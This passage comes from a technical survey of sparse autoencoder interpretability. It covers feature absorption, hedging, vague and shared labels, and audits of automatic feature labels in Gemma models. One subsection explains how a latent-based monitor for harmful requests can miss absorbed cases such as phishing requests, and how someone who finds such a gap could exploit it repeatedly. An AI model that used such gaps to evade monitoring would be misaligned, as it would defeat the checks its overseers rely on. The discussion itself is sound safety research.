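To test whether latent 1085 also encoded "starts with S", the researchers set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far Gemma's preference for "S" over other letters fell. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activated about five times as strongly as latent 6510, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". When the researchers first removed the part of its direction that lies along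 the probe, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

They turned this case into a measure. It starts from words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of the letter's main latents are silent. Such a word counts as absorbed if one latent matters much more than any other for the answer (a lead of at least 1.0 in the letter's score) and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. Then

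absorption rate = absorbed words ÷ words the probe classifies correctly

The rate rose as SAEs got wider and as they used fewer active latents per token. It is probably an underestimate, because it ignores cases where several latents share the letter or the main latent is still weakly active. The measurement also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the network has copied the letter to the position where it produces its answer, so changes at the word's position have little effect.

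SAEBench's version of the test avoids that limit. It directly calculates how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction instead of intervening, as described in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025). In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues used SAEBench to test a common design called BatchTopK, with about 40 latents active per token, and found an absorption rate of 0.49.

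First letters are convenient to test but unusual as a concept, because every word has exactly one, with no borderline cases. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts. Until more such results exist, a rate of 0.49 for spelling is weak evidence about the rate for a concept like "insults".

### Why sparsity rewards the exception

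Absorption follows from what SAE training rewards. Let *s* be the direction for "starts with S" and *w* the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. On the word "short", the network's activation vector is

h = s + w

An SAE can rebuild this vector exactly in two ways:

| Code | Active latents | Sum | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "Starts with S" and "short" | 1 × s + 1 × w | 2 |
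| Absorbing | "Short" only | √2 × (s + w)/√2 | 1.41 |

Neither code makes any error, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. If training penalises total activation, the absorbing code reduces that total by 0.59 units every time "short" appears. If training limits the number of active latents, the absorbing code frees one to represent something else.

The general latent must still activate on S-words that have no latent of their own. For these, *h* is just *s*. An encoder with the weights *s* − *w* activates on these words but not on the word that has its own latent, since it gives 1 on *s* and 1 − 1 = 0 on *s* + *w*. The exception exists only in the encoder. The latent's decoder direction is still exactly *s*, so a researcher who examined only what the latent adds to the network would find a "starts with S" feature with no exceptions.

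Partial absorption also pays. If the "short" latent takes over a fraction δ of the letter, the total activation is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This falls from 2 when δ is 0 to 1.62 at one half and 1.41 at 1, so training has a reason to go all the way. (The proof by Chanin and colleagues doesn't fix the length of the latent's direction at 1. In their version the total falls from 2 to 1, with the same conclusion.)

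The saving depends on a hierarchy, in which the specific concept never occurs without the general one. If "short" could appear without its S, the merged latent would add an S that wasn't there. Chanin and colleagues checked this by training small SAEs on four artificial features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one occurred only alongside another, the general latent did not activate when both were present. When the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time, the general latent stayed active on the pair, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

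Variation in strength had a similar effect. In another simulation, the general latent activated at 1 when its feature occurred alone at full strength, but at only 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. A weak activation may therefore come from text in which the concept is fully present, which is another reason for caution in dismissing weak activations as noise.

### Why reading the snippets doesn't help

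Let *C* be the set of inputs that fit the label, and *E* the exceptions within it. The latent activates on everything in *C* except *E*, and on nothing outside *C*, so every activating snippet that an explainer could receive fits the label. The label's recall is 1, and its precision is the share of *C* that lies outside *E*.

Larger samples, snippets from the whole activation range and more varied text help with labels that are too narrow, but they don't reveal hidden exceptions because they add only text that activates the latent.

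Grading is unlikely to reveal the gap either. Random text that produces no activation will rarely include an exception, just as it rarely includes other uses of "stop", and a single mistake would barely lower the score.

Near misses taken from similar latents are more promising. In the example above, the general direction *s* and the absorbing direction have a cosine of 0.71, so a search for similar latents would easily find the absorbing latent. Real cases can be harder. Latent 1085 had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, and it might not appear among the nearest neighbours of latent 6510.

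In Gemma 2 9B, latent 13143 activates on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and latent 13256 activates on "state". In a case study by Kim and colleagues, an interpretability researcher read the snippets for both and concluded that the first latent covers every word beginning with "sta" except "state". The labels were faithful when read separately, and the researcher found the exception only after seeing the two latents side by side.

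Kim and colleagues call this "incoherent splitting", meaning two latents divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary. It looks like absorption, but they didn't test whether the "state" latent also carries the "sta" direction. The interface showed eight snippets per latent, which is too few to establish that "state" is the only exception. By default, it also showed only pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.40, so it would miss absorbing latents below that threshold.

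### Splitting, hedging and over-broad labels

Three other problems can look like absorption. The table shows what each would do to the concept "starts with S":

| Problem | What happens | Effect of a wider SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | One latent covers S-words but not "short" | Worse |
| Feature splitting | One latent covers capital S and another lowercase s | More common |
| Feature hedging | The S latent also carries part of a related concept that has no latent | Less severe |
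| Over-broad label | The latent activates on S-words only in surnames, but the label omits the condition | Depends on the latent |

Feature splitting need not mislead anyone, because each latent can have a brief, accurate label. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". To detect a split, they train a classifier on a few latents and check whether adding another raises its F1 by more than 0.03. The "short" latent would barely raise F1, because it helps with only one word.

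Hedging is caused by the reconstruction loss, whereas absorption is caused by the sparsity penalty. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two artificial features, a general one and a specific one that occurred only with it. The latent mostly represented the general feature but included a component of the specific one, about a quarter as large, because rebuilding both features imperfectly gives a lower average error than rebuilding one perfectly. When two concepts are merely correlated, a hedged latent can also activate on the second concept by itself, so a label that names only the main concept is too narrow.

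They also found signs of hedging in a real SAE. When they added one latent to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and continued training, the new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The older latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets. Before the new latent was added, the "rel" latent had apparently represented part of the style sheet concept. They found some hedging at every SAE size they tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents.

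An absorbed latent's label is too broad because it covers words that don't activate the latent, and a better explainer can't fix it with a short qualification. The label "the word 'stop'" can be narrowed to "'stop' after 'don't'", but correcting "words starting with S" requires a list of exceptions with no common theme. The exceptions depend on which other latents the SAE has. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one activated on "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which now had its own latent. "Female words" was therefore a fair label for the first latent but false for the second, even though the language model was the same.

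The word "absorption" also has another meaning. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for cases where a family such as apple, banana and pear collapses into one shared "fruit" direction. Suppose that *k* members of the family are present at once, that each adds a component of size α to the shared direction, and that every active latent costs λ. Separate latents for the members rebuild the input exactly at a cost of *k*λ. One shared latent costs λ but leaves an error of α²*k*, so it is cheaper when

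λ > α²k ÷ (k − 1)

Here the general latent remains and the specific ones disappear, so "fruit" would be a complete label. In the alternative, each member's latent includes the shared direction, much as the "short" latent includes the letter S. Findings about absorption in the two senses can therefore be nearly opposite.

### Writing new text that ought to activate the latent

The first-letter test requires researchers to choose a concept in advance. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test latents without naming a concept. They give 15 snippets that activate a latent to GPT-4.1-mini and prompt it to write ten new texts of the same kind. The latent's "sensitivity" is the share of those texts that activate it.

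Despite its name, this measure is close to precision, except that it uses text similar to the examples instead of text that fits the label. Tian and colleagues leave written labels out of the prompt because they want to test the latent, not its description. When they included automatic labels, the new texts activated the latents less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

The main experiment used an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 latents, 2,061 activated often enough to test and still activated on short excerpts. Most of these had high sensitivity, but sensitivity scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Even among the 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on no more than a fifth.

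A latent could also score badly because the new texts were poor imitations. To check this, annotators compared new texts with a latent's real snippets, without knowing which texts were generated. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the real snippets. They gave the same rating to 83% of real activating snippets, so poor imitation probably explains few of the failures.

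Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. It also fell with size in all seven SAE designs in a further test, which used smaller SAEs for two language models. But the initial filter removed more latents from the larger SAEs (79% at a million latents, compared with 51% at 65,000), so the averages cover rather different selections of latents.

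Absorption is one possible cause of low sensitivity, but the test can't identify it and often won't detect small gaps. If a latent misses 2% of its concept's cases, ten independent texts would include a missed case only 18% of the time. The real chance may be lower, because GPT-4.1-mini imitates snippets that don't contain the missed cases. Latents with very low scores must miss much more than a single word.

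### SAEs designed to avoid absorption

If the gap is in the SAE, the most direct remedy is to train the SAE differently. Bussmann and colleagues introduced the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested groups of latents. Theirs has 65,536 latents, but the first 2,048, the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720 must each also reconstruct the input on their own. A latent for "starts with S" is useful in the smallest group, while a latent for "short" would normally appear only in a larger group. If the S latent didn't activate on "short", the smallest group would lack information about the first letter, and its reconstruction error would increase.

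| About 40 active latents per token | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The other drawback was about 50% more training time. The tradeoff seems worthwhile for anyone who relies on labels. But automatic label scores were about the same for both designs despite the tenfold reduction in absorption, as one would expect if the scores can't detect the gaps.

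Matryoshka SAEs also have more hedging, because their inner groups act as very narrow SAEs. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the inner groups less weight in training. Hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the two errors can partly cancel. In Gemma 2 2B, giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several measures over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs, while absorption stayed low. But a single weight can't balance the two errors for every pair of concepts, and both problems remain.

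In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build the hierarchy into the SAE. Each specific latent can have one parent and can activate only when that parent does. If "short" is a child of "starts with S", it can't be active while the S latent is inactive. They report that their SAEs match or exceed the best existing designs on absorption and splitting at many sizes. However, the rule ensures activation only for the chosen parent. "Short" is also an adjective and a word about size, and in a tree it can't have all three as parents.

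The rule can also pair unrelated latents as parent and child. Cao and colleagues found that it assigned a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" to a parent for times and days, because the parent was faintly active on political words. They therefore also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a similar safeguard, a penalty for errors made by the top-level latents alone.

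Other designs keep the latents in a flat list and change the training penalty. OrtSAE constrains the decoder directions, while *C²R* (2026) applies its penalty to the activations. *C²R* reports further improvement when the two are combined. None of these designs guarantees that a latent has no exceptions. In Tian and colleagues' tests, even Matryoshka SAEs lost sensitivity as they grew.

### What a silent latent means for a monitor

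Suppose a company monitors a chatbot with a latent labelled "harmful requests", and every snippet the staff have read fits the label. If another latent has absorbed requests for phishing emails, the monitor won't flag them. An alert is still good evidence of a harmful request, but requests that pass without an alert may also be harmful.

In ordinary traffic, a request is less likely to be harmful if the latent doesn't activate on it. If 1% of requests are harmful, and the latent misses a tenth of those and never activates on harmless ones, then about 0.1% of the requests that pass the monitor are harmful. But absorbed cases tend to share a subject or a wording, so a person who finds one can use it again and again.

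Switching a latent off has the same weakness. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter Gemma reported by setting the original letter's latent to zero and activating another letter's. The edit worked fully on some words and not at all on others. Absorption could explain part of this, since setting latent 6510 to zero does nothing on "short", where it is already zero.

The concept is still present in the network's activations, so a monitor can check for it there. In the worked example, the component of *h* along *s* is 1 whichever code the SAE uses. A linear probe measures something similar, but it needs labelled examples of the concept. Without them, a developer could measure the activations along the general latent's decoder direction, which absorption leaves intact in the worked example. In a real network, directions overlap, so this measurement would also pick up unrelated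 concepts and cause more false alarms.

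## Vague labels and labels shared by many features

A vague label is harder to refute than a precise one, because people can't agree on which inputs fit it. If a latent labeled "words starting with S" doesn't activate on "short", that one counterexample shows the label is false, since everyone agrees that "short" starts with S. Other labels are clear, and perhaps even correct, but fit so many features that they don't identify any one of them.

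The label "important words" is vague. Readers would pick out different words in the same sentence, so the label has no definite precision or recall. It would also be too broad for a latent that activates only on "Tuesday", because any sensible reading of it covers many other words.

The label "years between 2000 and 2003" is ambiguous rather than vague. It leaves open only whether the end years count, and each reading gives a definite set of years, so choosing one resolves the ambiguity. If the feature doesn't activate on 2002, the label is too broad under either reading.

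In one collection of hand-written labels, 101 different features are labeled "plural nouns". The label is about as definite as ordinary English gets, apart from awkward cases such as "police" and "data". It could describe a feature perfectly, but it doesn't distinguish these 101 features from one another.

### When two readers are both right

Suppose two people test the label "years between 2000 and 2003" on one example of each year from 2000 to 2003. One counts the end years and the other doesn't.

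| Feature activates on | End years count | End years don't count |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 and 2002 | Precision 0.5, recall 1 | Precision 1, recall 1 |
| All four years | Precision 1, recall 1 | Precision 1, recall 0.5 |

They agree about every activation and neither misreads the label, but they report different scores.

Huang and colleagues give examples of vague labels among those that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. It is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks, or whether "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" includes 1995. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover mozzarella, lasagne or both.

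Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous sentences from their audit, which was reasonable but left the vague part of each label untested. An automatic scorer usually applies one interpretation of a vague label without reporting which one. If the scorer and the explainer are similar models, they may also both use "related to" in a way that human readers don't, and the score would then overstate how useful the label is to people.

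The vaguest labels score poorly on some tests. Nearly every snippet contains something that fits the label "important words", so in detection a scorer that accepts them all gets only half right. A judge that can see which token activated the feature is more likely to accept the label, because it can usually find some reason to call that token important.

### Filtering out vague labels

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *SAEVerbalizer* when they trained a model to describe a latent's decoder direction in words, much as SAEExplainer does. They took their training labels from Neuronpedia and used a Qwen3 language model to filter them in two passes.

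In the first pass, the judge reads each label beside up to 12 activating snippets, with the most active token marked, and rates the label's specificity from 1 to 5. A precise label gets 5 and a vague umbrella term gets 2. Labels like "sentence endings" or "words with subsequent context" get at most 2 unless they name something more concrete that the marked tokens share. The judge must also reject a match if the label would fit almost any word in context.

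The second pass uses up to eight snippets and a stricter prompt with a warning against "things", "terms", "important words" and "context words". A label is used for training only if its specificity is at least 4, it fits at least 87.5% of the snippets, and the snippets themselves show a consistent pattern.

This scale treats vagueness as an extreme form of breadth. That works for "important words" but not for "years between 2000 and 2003", which is narrow but leaves unclear whether 2000 and 2003 are included. The judge also isn't shown any text on which the feature is inactive, so it can reject only labels that sound too broad. For example, it would easily accept "the word 'stop'" for a feature that activates only on "don't stop".

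Meng and colleagues were much less strict with the labels their own model wrote. They counted a new label as agreeing with the filtered one even if it covered a subset or superset of the same cases, so "nouns" would agree with "plural nouns in algebra".

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tries to prevent vague labels in image models, rather than filter them out after the explainer has written them. Images that strongly activate a neuron often share a broad attribute, such as the kind of object they show, so the resulting labels are too general. Adding similar images that only weakly activate the neuron made the candidate labels more specific.

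### A formal language for labels

Huang and colleagues doubt that natural language is the right medium for labels. They argue that vagueness helps in conversation because people can say a lot in few words and refine the meaning as they go, but labels don't allow that refinement. An explainer could write in a more careful, restricted English, but people would need training to read it, and a programming language might serve better.

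Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, built a language for this purpose after surveying thousands of features by hand. It has three basic elements. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches a word and its inflected forms, and a "field" matches a category of meaning. A label can put these in sequence, offer alternatives, make one optional or restrict them to a context. For a feature that activates on politicians' surnames after their titles, the label is

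[:field political title:][:field last name:]

GPT-4o-mini wrote labels of this kind for 100 latents per layer, using SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones and shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for two standard prompts. (The statistical evidence that they were no worse than ordinary labels is patchy. It held for all three SAEs only on the test of whether texts written from a label activate the latent.)

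The gain in clarity depends on the element. "Symbol" leaves no doubt about what fits, but a "field" is still an English phrase, so a language model has to judge what belongs in it, such as whether "rust" is in the field of colours. The formal structure defines how the parts of a label combine, but the parts themselves can still be vague.

### "Plural nouns" 101 times

Features can still share a label when labels are written in a more precise language. McCann (2026) calls this a "collision" in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* and argues that it is the reverse of polysemanticity and a separate problem.

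McCann counted identical labels among 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. People had written these labels for an earlier project, *Sparse Feature Circuits*. (The paper gives 470 features for one model and 277 for the other, with one duplicate, which doesn't add up to 722.)

| Quantity | Count |
|---|---|
| Features | 722 |
| Different labels | 235 |
| Features that share their label with at least one other | 593 (82.1%) |
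| Features that share it with at least nine others | 291 (40.3%) |
| Features labelled "plural nouns" | 101 (14.0%) |

He also measured how much a label reveals about *which* feature it belongs to. Picking out one of *N* equally likely features takes log₂ *N* bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. If *n* features share a label, a reader who knows the label still lacks log₂ *n* bits. On average, the missing information is

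Σ (n ÷ N) × log₂ n, summed over the different labels

If two of four features are labelled "plural nouns", one "she" and one "he", identifying one of the four takes 2 bits. The label "plural nouns" leaves 1 of those bits missing because two features share it. Half of the features have this label, so the average loss is 0.5 bits and the labels provide 1.5 bits on average.

In the real collection, identifying a feature exactly takes 9.50 bits of information, and the labels provide 6.65, or 70%. Without the other 2.85 bits, a reader is about as uncertain as if choosing among seven equally likely features. The label "plural nouns" alone accounts for about a third of the loss.

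This measures how well the labels identify individual features, not how good the descriptions are. Serial numbers would supply all 9.50 bits without describing any feature.

### Telling two features apart

On the if-and-only-if reading, a label can be true of two features only if they activate on exactly the same inputs, though they might still differ in layer, in strength or in their effect on the output. If they activate on different inputs, the label must be wrong for at least one of them, usually because it is too broad. This also applies to the incoherent splitting that Kim and colleagues describe.

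Some of the 101 features are probably of this second kind. The annotators' notes describe various "plural nouns" features as active in algebra, in scientific text or in several languages. Seventy features have notes, and 39 of those notes contain a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". McCann's count uses only the labels, so it leaves out distinctions that the annotators recorded.

He proposes a discrimination score to catch such cases. Suppose one feature activates on plural nouns in algebra and a similar one on plural nouns in recipes. A judge reads the algebra feature's label and estimates how likely each text is to activate that feature. The probabilities here are invented:

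| Text | Feature it activates | Estimate from "plural nouns" | Estimate from "plural nouns in algebra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both equations have real roots" | Algebra | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "Slice the onions thinly" | Recipes | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The score is the share of such pairs in which the feature's own text gets the higher estimate. The label "plural nouns in algebra" scores 1. "Plural nouns" leads to tied estimates, which small random differences would turn into a score of about 0.5, though the formula as printed gives no credit for an exact tie. McCann suggests comparing each feature with its eight most similar ones, using four pairs of texts for each, which would take about 32 times as much computation as ordinary detection scoring.

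This is a stricter version of testing on near misses, because each negative text comes from a specific rival feature. But it requires texts that activate each feature without the other. If one feature activates on all plural nouns and the other activates only on plural nouns in algebra, no text activates the algebra feature alone, and the score is undefined. McCann hasn't yet tried the method on real features.

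His alternative, which takes less computation, divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.009, but rewording one feature's label as "nouns in the plural" would restore that label's score to 0.95. Labelling more features could also lower an existing label's score even if its accuracy hadn't changed.

### How far the 82% figure extends

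The *Sparse Feature Circuits* project gathered features involved in particular tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, so the collection is not a random sample. The 15 most common labels cover 326 features, or 45% of the total, and all 15 concern singular and plural forms or the words "he" and "she". A random sample of the same size would probably contain far fewer features for plural nouns. But features are more likely to share a label as researchers label more of them, and an SAE can have hundreds of times as many features as this collection.

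Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 occur in at least two layers. McCann points out that features in different layers are distinct parts of the network, but they may carry the same information forward. If a noun's plural form matters in ten layers, ten separately trained SAEs may each have a latent for it, and "plural nouns" would be the right label for all ten. McCann accepts that some sharing may be harmless for this reason.

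Someone looking at a feature normally knows its layer as well as its label. The 101 "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 locations, each a specific component in a specific layer. If they were spread evenly, knowing the location would narrow the 101 candidates to five or six.

Counting identical strings can also miss shared labels that are worded differently. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three labels, but the 41 features that have them may well do the same thing.

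### Sharing among machine-written labels

McCann expects different features to share automatic labels at least as often as human ones, but he didn't measure any automatic labels. Exact repeats could easily be less common, because automatic explainers often write a whole sentence, while the people who labelled his 722 features used about three words for each. It would be more useful to check whether unrelated features get labels with similar meanings.

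Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) provide a small example in *Interpreto*, which presents a software library. They used GPT-4.1-nano to label directions in a small Qwen3 model, found with a method other than an SAE. The first ten labels include "Entity Names", "Entity References", "Named Entity Indicators", "Proper Noun Indicators" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". No two are identical, so none would count as a collision by McCann's measure. The explainer was instructed to write short labels that distinguish the concepts, but this is hard if it sees only one concept at a time.

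He and colleagues measured something similar on 2,000 latents from Llama 3.1 8B. They took the 10% of latent pairs whose decoder directions were least alike and counted what share had labels among the most similar 10% of all label pairs. If labels were unrelated to directions, the share would be about 10%.

| Labels | Unlike pairs with very similar labels | Average label similarity in unlike pairs |
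|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default (GPT-4o-mini) | 15.9% | 0.475 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.7% | 0.406 |
| SAEExplainer | 3.7% | 0.383 |

The default labels did worse than chance, perhaps because they rely on stock phrases. For example, two latents were labeled "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". SAEExplainer instead described the first as page styling and the second as code for setting up databases. The default labels may also have done worse than chance because some of the least similar directions are near opposites that concern the same subject.

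The percentages can't show how much sharing there is overall, because the cut-off for "very similar" depends on the other labels and would rise if every label became vaguer. Very specific labels also do well on this test even if they are too narrow.

### When a shared label is the right one

Some features within a single SAE may be similar enough to share a label. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested hundreds of SAEs and found distinct latents with nearly identical decoder directions. These duplicates were most common among the latents that contribute most to the total activation. Giving two such latents different labels could suggest a distinction that doesn't exist. Boggust and colleagues list consistent labels for similar features as an advantage of their language.

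Whether a shared label is a problem depends on how someone uses it. A researcher searching for everything that responds to plural nouns would want to find all 101 features. But if a paper reports that "the plural-noun feature" causes a model's answer, readers can't tell which of the 101 features that is. Giving the layer and the feature's index number would identify it.

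## How often labels fail, and who or what is at fault

Two audits of SAE latents in Google's Gemma 2 models found fairly similar failure rates, 38% and about 50%, but nearly opposite causes. In the smaller audit, the label was at fault in every failure. In the larger one, the latent was at fault in more than four in five failures, because the experts could find no pattern in its snippets for a label to describe.

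### Fifty labels checked by hand

Parkhamchuk and Payne used Delphi, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer, to label the first 50 latents of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. A person wrote a second label for each latent for comparison. A good label had to account for most of the latent's activations, hold up on edge cases, have clear boundaries, fit in one or two short sentences and mention any clear effect on the output. Of the 50 labels, 19 failed because they missed at least one of these criteria.

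| What was wrong with the label | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes inputs, although the latent is about the next token | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

One of the two factually wrong labels was "short substrings" for latent 36, which detects tokens ending in "u". The other was for latent 6, which responds to nouns about television, but the label named the preposition "on", which often comes just before "TV". One unclear label, for latent 44, was 89 words long and listed weekday markers and time ranges. The person described the same pattern in 14 words, as the dates and times in formal event announcements.

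With 50 latents, the 95% interval around the 38% failure rate runs from about 26% to 52%. The rate also depends on the criteria, which are in some ways stricter than the if-and-only-if reading. Under them, a label can fail for being too long, even though an 89-word label can be accurate, or for omitting a latent's effect on the output, even if it is right about the inputs. If those two groups are not counted as failures, 9 of the 50 labels (18%) failed, but some of the labels that omitted an output effect may also have described the inputs badly.

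None of the four categories covers a latent with no pattern, so a failure in the audit could be attributed only to the label, even though Parkhamchuk and Payne came to suspect the latents as well.

### Three experts and 16,384 latents

Kim and colleagues designed DECODE to separate the two causes. Three interpretability researchers used it to sort all 16,384 latents of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B into five categories:

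| Category | What the expert finds | Source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels fit the pattern in the snippets | None |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared surface pattern | Explainer |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | Explainer |
| Incoherent splitting | Two latents divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | SAE |
| Noisy activation | The snippets have no coherent pattern | SAE |

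For each latent, the experts saw 20 snippets, five from each quartile of activation strength. They also saw labels from three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and each label's fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. The interface groups similar phrases from the three labels, on the theory that a description is more reliable if several explainers produce it independently.

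The experts first compared pairs of similar latents to find incoherent splits, such as the "sta" and "state" pair. They then judged whether the labels fit the remaining latents, and finally looked for the source of each failure.

Each expert spent about two hours on this and settled the category of only 85 to 106 latents by hand. A classifier trained on those judgements sorted the rest. When it judged single latents, it used 11 statistics about label scores, agreement between explainers and activations, so it never read a snippet or a label. The final totals were:

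| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Noisy activation | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Missed syntax | 0.4% | 7% | 5% |
| Missed context | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Incoherent splitting | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

### How far to trust the totals

To check these categories, one of the researchers built a reference set from the 233 latents that at least one expert had categorised by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a category for each latent and gave reasons, and the researcher made the final decision without seeing the experts' choices. The measure was macro-F1, the equally weighted average of the F1 scores for the five categories.

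The experts' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. Random guessing among five categories would score about 0.2 at best. The reference set is harder than the SAE as a whole because DECODE directs experts to ambiguous latents. Two rare categories, with 27 latents between them, also make up two-fifths of the score. Even so, the classifier made more than 99% of the category assignments behind the table above.

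The experts' manual judgements support the same conclusion less strongly. Together, they classified 61 latents as noisy activation and 20 as one of the two explainer failures, a ratio of about three to one, compared with between five and nine to one in the final totals.

The experts disagreed mainly about where to draw the border between well-explained and noisy, which largely determines both main figures. They were stricter than the reference set. Their final categories, including those the classifier assigned, agreed with the reference set on 67–87% of its noisy latents but only 55–75% of its well-explained ones. If the researcher who built the reference set drew the border in the right place, the true share of good labels could be above half.

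Label scores alone did much worse at finding noise. Kim and colleagues tried a rule that applied DECODE's default thresholds without human judgement. It classified 58% of the noisy latents as well-explained and only 10% as noisy. Keeping every latent above a score threshold would therefore keep many whose snippets have no clear theme.

Reading the labels first can also mislead a person. Expert 2 usually looked at the explainers' shared phrases before the snippets. For latent 10361 the shared phrase was "missing". The expert searched the snippets for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels, but later noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same expert reversed two other decisions the same way. The other two experts guessed from the snippets first, and Kim and colleagues saw no such anchoring in those two experts' work. Three reversals by one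 person are slight evidence, but reading the snippets first takes no extra effort.

### Why the audits blame different things

Part of the conflict comes from the categories Kim and colleagues used. They did not assess whether labels were readable, so a latent with an accurate 89-word label could count as well-explained. They also had no category for latents whose role is to influence the model's output. The snippets that activate such a latent may share only the word that comes next. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that output-based and polysemantic latents may need a category separate from noisy activation.

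If the 50 labels from the smaller audit went through DECODE, the three unreadable labels would probably pass, leaving 16 failures. If all seven output latents counted as noisy, the latents would be at fault in 7 of those 16 cases, or 44%. That is much closer to DECODE's figure than zero is, but still only about half of it.

The experts had less evidence to work with, which could account for some of the remaining difference. They judged fixed snippets at about one latent a minute, so "no coherent pattern" in DECODE means that an expert didn't see one in 20 snippets, a quarter of which came from the weakest activations. One expert asked for a way to type in new text and see whether the latent activated. Parkhamchuk and Payne could run such tests and look up the tokens that a latent promotes. The audits also covered different models and layers, so the latents may differ in quality.

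### Four scores instead of one

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to separate bad labels from bad features without a human judge. They give each label four scores:

- **Clarity:** how reliably texts written from the label activate the feature more than random texts do.
- **Responsiveness:** how reliably ordinary texts that fit the label activate the feature more than texts that don't.
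- **Purity:** how consistently the feature's strongest activations in ordinary text fit the label.
- **Faithfulness:** how much more often the concept appears in the network's output when the researchers change the feature's activation.

Clarity and responsiveness are both |2 × AUC − 1|, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For faithfulness, let R₀ be the share of outputs that contain the concept when the feature is switched off, and R the highest share that any tested activation produces. The score is then

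(R − R₀) ÷ (1 − R₀), or 0 if R is below R₀

The combination of clarity and purity scores suggests whether the label or the feature is at fault. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". Most texts about belts don't activate it, so clarity is low, but the snippets that do activate it contain the word, so purity is high. The label is at fault because it is too broad. Another feature's label names its main concept correctly, but many strong activations come from other text, so purity is low. Puri and colleagues conclude that this feature is polysemantic.

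Low purity doesn't show whether the label or the feature is at fault, however. Puri and colleagues accept a feature with several unrelated meanings as long as its label covers them all. A label that names only one of a feature's two meanings would have low purity, and so would a complete label for a feature with many stray activations. Rewriting the label could fix only the first problem.

Their comparisons of different labels and SAEs are more informative. They scored Neuronpedia's labels and labels from their own improved prompt for SAEs of two sizes, both for Gemma 2 2B:

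| SAE | Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 latents | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 16,000 latents | Improved prompt | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 65,000 latents | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 65,000 latents | Improved prompt | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The better prompt raised every score, so some of the original failures were due to the labels. But with the same prompt, scores were lower for the larger SAE, whose latents are probably more specific and harder to put into words. The choice of SAE therefore matters too. (Puri and colleagues used *FADE* itself to improve their prompt, which may exaggerate its advantage.)

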